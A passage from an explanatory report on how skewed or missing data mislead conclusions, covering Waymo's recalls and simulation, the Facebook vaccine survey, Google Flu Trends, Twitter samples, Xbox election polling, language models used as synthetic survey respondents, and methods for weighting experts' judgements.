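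Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can alter how the Waymo car drives, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe in words a change of weather, a time of day or an entire scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have recorded at the same place.

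Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a fire, an elephant, a palm-lined tropical street under snow and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The company says the model lets it explore situations its cars have never directly observed. However, people have filmed elephants and floods, so Genie 3's training data may include such conditions even if Waymo's own records do not. This resembles the Dubai rainstorm, where weather models apparently relied on storms in other regions. A failure that nobody has filmed would be harder to simulate.

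The demonstrations show that the model can generate convincing scenes, but not that the scenes make Waymo's cars drive better. Waymo's announcement includes no comparison of simulated and real lidar data from the same kind of rare event, or of software trained with and without the scenes. To make the second comparison, Waymo could train one version of its software with simulated floods and another without, then test both on recordings of real floods, much as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones.

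Floods are hard for such a simulator to model accurately. A car can get through only if the water is shallow enough, and a video of the surface may not show the depth. Still water can also reflect laser pulses away from the sensor. If the simulated lidar data don't reproduce this, software trained on them may miss real floods even if it recognises simulated ones.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

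On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The car had recognised the flood, so not knowing what one looks like can't fully explain the failure. According to the filing, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop when they detected such water on faster roads, which suggests a problem with the rule for deciding when to stop. A car that stops needlessly on a fast road may get hit from behind, but a car that enters deep water may go out of control. If the second mistake is 49 times as bad as the first, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 2%. More pictures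 of floods could help the car estimate that chance, but engineers would still have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes. The car may also have misjudged the depth. The evidence doesn't settle the cause, because Waymo left that space in the filing blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. In May it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the regulator, NHTSA.

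A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo explained that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

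By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software. It was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. But the problem returned in the autumn. Waymo cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

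Waymo soon stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it still had no permanent remedy. The 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn don't show whether the June software helped, since the cars may have met many more closed lanes in one period than in the other.

### Missing data, perception or the decision rule

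Two other recalls concern rules that human drivers learn early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the new software had fixed this, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the software was in place. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports this inquiry and the second recall, which followed a collision at an intersection. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to fix that fault on 6 November.

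The official accounts are short, so some entries in the table are inferences.

| Case | Were data missing? | Did perception fail? | Did the decision rule fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | No, operators had met people crossing away from crossings | Yes, the software never classified her as a pedestrian | Yes, it didn't expect jaywalking and limited emergency braking |
| School buses | Unlikely, because they are common | Apparently not, since the cars first stopped | Yes, the cars moved off too early |
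| Flooded road | Possibly, on the depth of water | Partly at most, since the car detected the water | Yes, it slowed but didn't stop |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Unlikely, because closures are common | Yes, the cars missed the signs | Unclear |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possibly | Possibly, through the wrong priorities |
| Police officer's directions | Unclear | Yes, the car lost sight of the officer | Probably, since it didn't wait for the officer to reappear |

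None of these cases clearly involves a condition that had never occurred. Gaps in the training data could still have contributed, because perception software often fails on unusual versions of familiar things. It may have learned from many pedestrians and bicycles but few people pushing a bicycle at night. Simulation could supply more examples of these combinations.

Simulation can also expose a bad decision rule, but only if somebody has specified the right behaviour. The car could have slowed down in thousands of simulated floods and passed every test, if engineers had counted slowing down as a success. Knowing that a car should stop for deep water, or wait until a school bus switches off its lights, is a different kind of expert knowledge from knowing what a flood or a school bus looks like.

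Waymo's first response to the floods, and later to the closed lanes, was to keep its cars away from them, a remedy that Sheth and Thirunarayan don't mention. This lowers q(x), the chance of meeting condition x in use, so the software's behavior in that condition matters less. The remedy works quickly and requires no new training, but it depends on knowing where the condition will arise, which is easier for a planned closure than for a sudden flood. It also means the cars collect hardly any further data on the condition, so the company has to learn about it from simulation, test tracks or human drivers.

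### Waymo's safety record and its critics

Rivers notes that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, that distance would produce about 154 reported injuries, so a large reduction in injuries should be easy to detect. Deaths are much rarer, and even a fleet that caused none would need to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

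Such comparisons also depend on where and when the cars drive. Waymo says it uses comparable human benchmarks, but its record covers only the conditions in which it lets its cars operate. Since the recalls, it has excluded some roads and weather in which the cars had performed badly.

Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that nobody can find every rare event on the road, and that simulation lets it test some of them in advance. It insists on simulated traffic that reacts to the car, because in a recorded replay other drivers do the same thing whatever the car does. An automated critic looks for bad driving in millions of real miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones.

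Waymo prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors", but it also uses expert knowledge. It gives its cars detailed maps, which it calls a powerful prior, and a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The safety system matches the last stage in von Rueden and colleagues' taxonomy, where knowledge is used to check a model's outputs. Unless Waymo added this system after the school bus incidents, those incidents suggest that the checks left out some traffic laws or didn't work reliably.

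The critics focus on particular situations instead of the average. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities. NHTSA and NTSB are investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. California's regulator called the freeway incidents an "imminent hazard to public safety".

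Both sides may be right, because driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still behave dangerously in rare conditions. Sun and colleagues' weather model also scored well overall while failing on the strongest cyclones. The autumn freeway incidents put construction workers in the lanes at risk, but Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so the incidents wouldn't appear in its crash statistics.

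Mistakes by cars with the same software are also less independent than mistakes by human drivers. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. An undiscovered fault may therefore appear in many cars at once when they reach the same road, so a regulator may reasonably restrict a fleet after a few such days, even if its cars crash less often than human drivers on average.

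## Studies of conclusions drawn from social media and other skewed sources

Waymo's crash record covers only the roads and weather in which the company lets its cars drive. Social media data are similarly limited to people who use a platform and choose to post or answer there. Occasionally, researchers can measure how wrong conclusions from such data were by comparing them with an official count, an election result or a fuller version of the same data. Sheth and Thirunarayan's proposed remedy for skewed data is to describe the bias. These comparisons can show whether such a description would have been enough to tell a sound conclusion from an unsound one.

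### The Facebook survey of vaccine uptake

From April 2020 to June 2022, Carnegie Mellon University ran a daily US survey about COVID-19 with Facebook's help. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how the survey worked. Each day, Facebook showed an invitation in the news feeds of a random sample of its active adult users. Those who clicked went to a questionnaire on a separate site. Facebook never received their answers, but the university told Facebook which users had responded so that the company could calculate weights from what it knew about them. About 250,000 people responded each week.

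The 2021 vaccination campaign offered a rare chance to check the results, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the CDC's count with the Facebook survey, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, and a poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos.

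| | Facebook survey | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per round | 1,000 per round |
| Recruitment | Invitation in the news feed | Text message or email | Post to a random sample of addresses |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Respondents with no education beyond high school (39% of adults) | 19%, or 21% after weighting | 14%, or 39% after weighting | 35%, or 39% after weighting |

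The Facebook survey of 250,000 people had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points by the usual formula. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. A simple random sample of nine people would also typically miss a share near 50% by about 17 points. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 across all US adults between having had a vaccine and answering the survey was enough to produce an error that large.

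Education explains part of why Facebook's estimate of vaccination was about 11 points too high. Its weights didn't correct for education, and people with less education were less likely to have had a vaccine. In the Household Pulse at the end of March, 39% of people with no education beyond high school had had one, compared with 67% of those with a postgraduate degree. But if the Household Pulse had the right rate for each level of education, correcting the mix of education levels in Facebook's sample would have lowered its estimate by only about 3 points. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still far too high.

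How the surveys recruited their respondents seems to have mattered more than how they weighted them. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll by age and gender alone, in a rough imitation of Facebook's weights, its overestimate grew only from one percentage point to two. Ipsos recruits its panel by post and gives tablets and internet access to members who have no internet at home. That round included only 21 such members, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by another half a point.

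The skew may have come more from which Facebook users accept a survey invitation than from who uses Facebook. *Media use and vaccine resistance* reports a poll in which 70% of regular Facebook users had been vaccinated or planned to be, about the same as the general public. Among people who regularly used Facebook but none of the other news sources listed, the figure was only 53%. A survey on Facebook could therefore come out too high or too low, depending on which users respond. This poll wasn't a random sample either, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

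Bradley and colleagues also checked three other online surveys, all small or medium-sized, and two of them missed the official figure too, so a smaller survey isn't automatically more accurate.

### Whether a skewed survey can track changes

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they helped design and run. They accept that it overestimated vaccine uptake, but say they built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms and to compare places, which requires many respondents in every city every day. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody sick in their community closely followed the official case counts.

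They also argue that a survey's error can grow without its sample becoming more skewed. Suppose half the population is keen on vaccines, and keen people are twice as likely as the others to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. The survey then overestimates uptake by a fifth at every stage of the campaign. When 15% of people are vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18%, and when 60% are, it is 72%. The error grows from 3 to 12 percentage points although nobody has become more or less willing to respond.

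This example is evidence against the charge that the survey's data got worse, but it also supports one of the criticisms. Uptake rose by 45 points, while the survey showed a rise of 54. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising in the real data. The survey's designers had advised analysts to concentrate on changes over time, reasoning that errors would probably stay constant over short periods. That advice is close to the description of bias that Sheth and Thirunarayan had in mind. Analysts who followed it would have got the direction of change right but overestimated its size.

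The survey did better at ranking the states. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Bradley and colleagues found a correlation between the survey's ranking and the CDC's of only 0.31 in late March but 0.78 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the states had similar rates in March, so they would have been hard to rank even with a good survey. In their simulations, ranking the states as well as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. So the same data could be worth fewer than 10 random respondents for estimating the national average and thousands for deciding which states needed help.

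Rankings are reliable only if the skew is similar in all the places compared, and it clearly varied between countries. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the international version of the survey had an average error of 37%, while a survey about a tenth of its size had an average error of 14%.

Some of the error may have come from the wording of the question rather than from selection. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that people who were embarrassed to be unvaccinated may have found it easier to answer the Axios–Ipsos question truthfully. Nobody had put both questions to the same population, so this remains a guess. If it is right,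 even good weights would not correct this part of the error.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The CDC published the same figure from doctors' reports, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 of the CDC's data points and kept those that matched best. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they peaked in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the engineers had to throw out. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual season.

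Google revised the system that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In February 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google may have caused some of the error itself by starting to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes probably led more of them to search for flu treatments. Even a careful description of the users would miss this skew, because it came from a change in the website rather than in who used it.

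Adding a little information would have prevented most of the trouble. The table shows the average error, in percentage points of all doctor visits, on weeks not used to build the models.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.49 |
| The CDC's earlier figures, adjusted for the time of year | 0.31 |
| Both, plus Google's own recent errors | 0.23 |

Old official figures were more accurate than Google's current estimates, and combining the two cut Google's error by more than half. The combination also had about a quarter less error than the official figures alone, so the search data still helped.

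*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) presents a model, ARGO, that combines past flu levels with search data and keeps recalculating the weight of each search term. It was more accurate than all earlier models that relied on Google searches. Because it also used the flu history, it needed fewer search terms, an average of 14 out of 100 each week. ARGO can adapt when search habits change, but only because it keeps receiving doctors' reports that make the change detectable.

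### Twitter's users, its data feed and elections

Data from Twitter (now X) can be skewed at several stages. Only some people use the platform, and the mix of users changes. For example, the party mix of its US users reversed between 2023 and 2025. Some users post far more than others, and for years most researchers saw only part of what users posted.

Twitter used to offer a free feed of tweets that matched a researcher's chosen keywords, places or users. If the matches exceeded 1% of all tweets, Twitter supplied only some of them and didn't explain how it chose them. The full stream, called the Firehose, was very expensive. In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) collected tweets about Syria from both sources for four weeks from December 2011, getting 1,280,344 from the Firehose and 528,592 from the free feed.

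The free feed was least complete when activity about Syria surged, because that was when the limit took effect. When Morstatter and colleagues drew random samples of the same size from the Firehose, these reproduced the ranking of the most popular hashtags very well, whereas the free feed sometimes ranked them in an order negatively correlated with the true one. On an average day, the feed also identified only about four of the ten users retweeted by the most people. It was more reliable for longer lists and longer periods, finding 53 of the top 100 users on an average day and 73 when the researchers pooled all four weeks.

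*When is it Biased?* (2014) gives a way to check Twitter's free keyword feed for bias without paying for the Firehose. Twitter also offered a random 1% of all tweets. If a tenth of all tweets concern some topic, filtering the random sample for that topic gives an unbiased dataset a tenth the size of the one from the keyword feed. The paper uses the smaller dataset to detect periods when the larger one is misleading, much as old CDC figures could have revealed the errors of Google Flu Trends.

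Even the Firehose, Twitter's full stream of public tweets, can misrepresent voters. In 2010, Tumasjan and colleagues reported that six German parties' shares of mentions on Twitter closely matched their shares of the vote in the 2009 federal election. They had counted only parties already in parliament. Critics later showed that the Pirate Party, which was popular online but won just 2% of the vote, had more mentions than any of the six. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj tried similar methods on the 2010 US congressional elections and found no correlation with the results.

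The German result depended on leaving out the Pirate Party, a choice that looked reasonable but had nothing to do with how people come to tweet about a party. Nothing in the method justified that choice. Once journalists started to treat Twitter as a poll, campaigns had a reason to inflate their own numbers, and some did.

### An accurate forecast from Xbox users

In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won every state but two. The error helped convince pollsters that they needed representative samples. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) revisited whether such samples are necessary, using a sample that clearly differed from the electorate.

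Over the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, 345,858 Xbox users answered at least one of a series of daily polls. Men made up 93% of the sample, compared with 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65%, compared with 19%. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

Wang and colleagues corrected the answers in five steps.

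1. They recorded each person's sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Everyone supplied these details before their first poll, so nobody could later adjust them to fit a change of candidate.
2. They divided the electorate into every possible combination of these characteristics, which gave 176,256 groups. There were only about two respondents per group on average.
3. They estimated Obama's support in each group with a statistical model. The model learns the effect of each characteristic from everybody who shares it, and treats effects with little data behind them cautiously. It can therefore make an estimate for older women in Ohio from older men, younger women and other people in Ohio.
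4. They averaged the groups, giving each a weight equal to its share of the electorate. They took these shares from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.
5. They turned current support into a forecast of the result, using polls and results from the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008. In the past, large early leads had tended to shrink and incumbents had done better than their polls.

On the day before the election, the estimate from the fourth step was within 0.6 percentage points of the national result. The average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points. The method worked even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users. It estimated Obama's support among them at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The final forecast gave Obama an 88% chance of winning.

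The third step is the riskiest, because it fills in groups with few or no respondents. The model adds up the effects of age, sex and the other characteristics, so it assumes that none of them changes the effect of another. It also assumes that an Xbox user who took part resembles other voters with the same eight characteristics. The second assumption was probably close to the truth, because party and past vote are such strong guides to how somebody will vote. The Facebook survey had no comparable information. It had no question about party, although partisanship was related both to vaccination and to answering surveys.

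The outside knowledge was also unusually good. Exit polls from four years earlier described the electorate in detail, and it hadn't changed much since. Wang and colleagues published their forecast after the election but took care to use only information available beforehand. Their result still comes from a single election, and pollsters who weighted their samples carefully did badly in 2016 and 2020.

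The Xbox data also revealed a skew in ordinary polls. Pollsters had reported large swings between the candidates during the campaign. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) used the Xbox respondents' party affiliation to show that much of this movement arose because Democrats and Republicans became more or less willing to answer polls at different times. Little of it came from people changing their minds.

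### Language models in place of survey respondents

Language models learn from text that some people chose to write and publish, so their answers to questions of opinion may be skewed too. Santurkar and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and found that the models' answers were closer to the views of some demographic groups than others. Most later work also focused on the United States or a few other countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) therefore introduced a test that compares models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey across countries, languages and historical periods.

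Some researchers and companies go further and replace respondents with language models. They describe a person to the model, for example a woman in her thirties with a degree, and prompt it to answer as she would. This resembles the Xbox correction, with the language model supplying the estimate for each group. Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 imitated respondents to a US election survey, and the simulated and real answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

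Later tests have mostly been discouraging. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and measured how many real people it would take to estimate the average answer more accurately. One randomly chosen person's answer was closer to the true average than a model's simulated answers in 47.5% of cases. Two people did better in 61% of cases, 16 in over 86% and 128 in 98%.

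In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a US survey and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They compared each model with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The models at best equalled the table on the US questions, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones.

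The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. A company using these answers to choose which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in at least half the cases. Chen and colleagues found that the models reproduced overall averages reasonably well, which may be why earlier tests looked good.

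A simulated population can match all of a real population's averages and still contain the wrong people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from real people to the nearest simulated person. Their score divides this by the distance from real people to the nearest other real person, concentrating on those who are hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulation is as good as a second human sample, and higher scores are worse.

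| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey (US) | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The same, but keeping the correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row describes people whose opinions have no connection with one another, yet they resembled real people more closely than the language models' simulations did. However, both statistical methods had access to the real answers and the models did not, so the comparison shows the value of real data more than it shows that models know nothing about people. Stronger models and fuller prompts narrowed the gap, and some came close to the second row or beat it, but none reached the third. Neither this study nor the one by Chen and colleagues covers the strongest models of late 2026.

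Simulated answers can be useful if an analyst also has some real ones to correct them. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and 70% of them support a policy. The analyst also asks 500 real people, and 55% support it, but the model's answers for those same 500 give 68%. The model is 13 points too high for this group, so the simplest correction subtracts 13 points from 70%, giving an estimate of 57%.

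Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested corrections of this kind on questions about nutrition, politics and economics. Simulation alone produced biases of 24% to 86%, and the correction brought them below 5%. They found that analysts should use most of their real answers for the correction rather than, as is common, for training the model. The effective sample size rose by only 14% at most, so 500 real people would count for as many as 570. Those 500 must also represent the population, or the corrected estimate will share their skew.

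Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, apply the idea of an effective sample size to a language model. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, but beyond some number they add only false precision. To find that number, Huang and colleagues take old questions with known human answers and look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the margins of error still include the human result for most of these questions. If that number is 50, the analyst should treat the model as a sample of about 50 people, even if it has produced a million answers. The number differs between models and subjects, and it applies to a new question only if that question resembles the old ones.

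### Answers that a search engine never learned

A model can also train on the records of a single platform. Search engines learn which pages suit a query largely from users' clicks, but users can click only on pages the engine shows them. If the engine fails to identify a page as relevant, it won't show the page, nobody will click on it, and the next version will learn from data with the same gap.

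Prakash, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels*, prove that if a fact is missing from the training data, no method that uses only that data can recover it. In their example, a model that learns only from clicks can't discover that an exon is part of a gene if no click has ever connected a query about exons with a page about genes. The proof assumes that facts are independent of one another, so nothing else in the data is evidence for the missing one. This makes the result almost inevitable, and Prakash and colleagues accept that the assumption doesn't fully hold in practice. More clicks can reveal a fact that is sparse in the data, but not one that is absent because the search engine never shows the page.

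To fill the gaps, Prakash and colleagues developed a method called SKIM. A small language model reads each page and writes roughly ten queries that the page could answer. The system then looks for similar queries from real users and adds the new query-page pairs to the training data. The researchers tested SKIM on searches from Microsoft's Bing, where people had judged which pages were relevant, and on Wikipedia titles, where the researchers had removed some of the correct categories to imitate the effect of clicks. The table shows the share of correct answers that appeared among a program's first 100 suggestions.

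| Training data | Bing searches | Wikipedia titles |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Original data, reweighted to correct for selection | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Best method that used only the original data | 39.5% | 19.3% |
| Original data plus SKIM's additions | 52.4% | 28.3% |

Reweighting made the Bing results worse, which fits the theory, since reweighting can't restore pairs that are missing from the data. SKIM's advantage came from two outside sources: the text of the pages and what the language model had already learned. Without the page text, SKIM still reached 48.8% on the Bing searches, so most of the improvement probably came from the language model. That model had also learned from skewed text, but its gaps differed from those in the click records.

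An ordinary test, on data with the same gaps as the training data, could have led engineers to reject SKIM. When Prakash and colleagues ran such a test on Wikipedia data with a second search program, the versions without outside knowledge found about 43% of the listed answers and the version with SKIM found only 38%. On the complete data, SKIM was more than 8 points ahead of every rival. The incomplete test had counted many of its correct suggestions as mistakes. In a live trial on a search engine, SKIM increased advert clicks per query by 1.23%. This gain is small but more trustworthy, because real users could click on the new suggestions.

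### Researchers' access to platform data

Researchers outside social media companies now find it harder to repeat a comparison like the one between Twitter's two feeds. Twitter ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use.

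By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request data that the public can't see. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

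Internal data could show which posts a platform promotes, which users write most of them and how a change to the website alters what people do. With Google Flu Trends, outsiders could only guess at the effect of such changes. But the law covers research into systemic risks within the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, so it gives no general right to measure how well a platform's users represent a population. A platform also can't supply data about people who don't use it. Even with every record Facebook held, Bradley and colleagues would have needed the CDC's count of vaccinations to find the 17-point error.

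## How reliable the experts' knowledge is

The CDC could expose the error in Facebook's survey because the agency's own figure came from vaccination records. Much of the outside knowledge that engineers and scientists rely on is less reliable. A specialist's estimate of how often a valve will jam may be no better than the sparse data it supplements.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

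An expert who gives a 90% range for an unknown quantity claims a 90% chance that the range contains the true value. People's 90% ranges typically contain it only about half the time. People are similarly overconfident about single statements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time.

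Experts can still do much better than laypeople. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave 75% ranges for four outcomes of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three of the four outcomes should have fallen inside each person's ranges, but the average was 1.8 for the experts and 0.5 for the laypeople. Expertise doesn't always help this much, because experts tend to make better guesses but also give narrower ranges, and the two effects can cancel out.

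An analyst who turns an overconfident expert's range into a prior gives the expert too much weight. Suppose the expert's errors follow a bell curve and the 90% ranges capture the truth half the time. The ranges are then about 2.4 times too narrow. Since a prior's weight falls with the square of its width, the expert gets about six times too much weight.

### Cooke's method

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into numbers. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a method that tests experts before relying on them. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe this method in *Expert Elicitation*.

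1. The analyst writes calibration questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.
2. For these questions and for the questions of real interest, each expert gives three values. The expert believes that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest.
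3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions.
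6. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions, using these weights.

A simplified version of the third step counts only how many true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert averages one miss and has a 7% chance of three or more, a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more. Accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, while information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

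The last step should average the experts' whole distributions, not just the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely.

Nine specialists who estimated the damage that invasive species do in the North American Great Lakes also answered 13 calibration questions. Their accuracy scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of the specialists received any weight. Their reputations would have been a poor guide to accuracy, since Colson and Cooke report that experts' ratings of one another reflect experience and publications but don't predict performance.

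### Whether performance weights help

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, although only about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts should score that low.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, objects that this calculation treats the calibration questions as independent. If five questions concern oil prices in successive years, a single surprise can make an expert miss all five. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in the worst case. Dependence also occurs in practice. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to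 13 independent ones. Some of the rejected experts may therefore have been better than their scores suggest.

Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by calculating them from 80% of each study's calibration questions and applying them to the rest, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. They were less accurate, though, with an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

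The result depends on the measure, which multiplies accuracy by information, as the weights do. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier tests for using such a measure, and for judging the weights on the same questions that had set them. Testing the weights on questions that were held back addresses only the second criticism.

Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the panels' middle estimates came to the truth, which the weights don't reward directly. Averaging experts' best guesses, the usual practice, produced errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted distributions did, and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted ones did. Switching from averaged guesses to performance-weighted distributions therefore cut the error by 39%, though they call it a 65% reduction. Most of the reduction came from asking experts for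 full distributions. The weights cut the error by about another 12%, measured on the same questions used to set them.

Weighting experts makes sense only if some are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues checked this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed the typical shuffled panel's about half the time. It did in 42 of the 49 studies. But Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with test questions may help little. These findings are compatible, because differences between experts can be real and still be hard to measure with ten questions.

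*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared Cooke's method with another way of combining experts' judgements on 45 older studies, and the other method usually gave the true answer a higher probability. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found that weighting experts by their performance can improve judgements about ecology, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They see the main benefit in testing the experts, which shows decision-makers how far they can trust the panel.

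### The Sheffield framework

Cooke's method does not require experts to agree. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, seeks a judgement that the whole group can defend. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the procedure.

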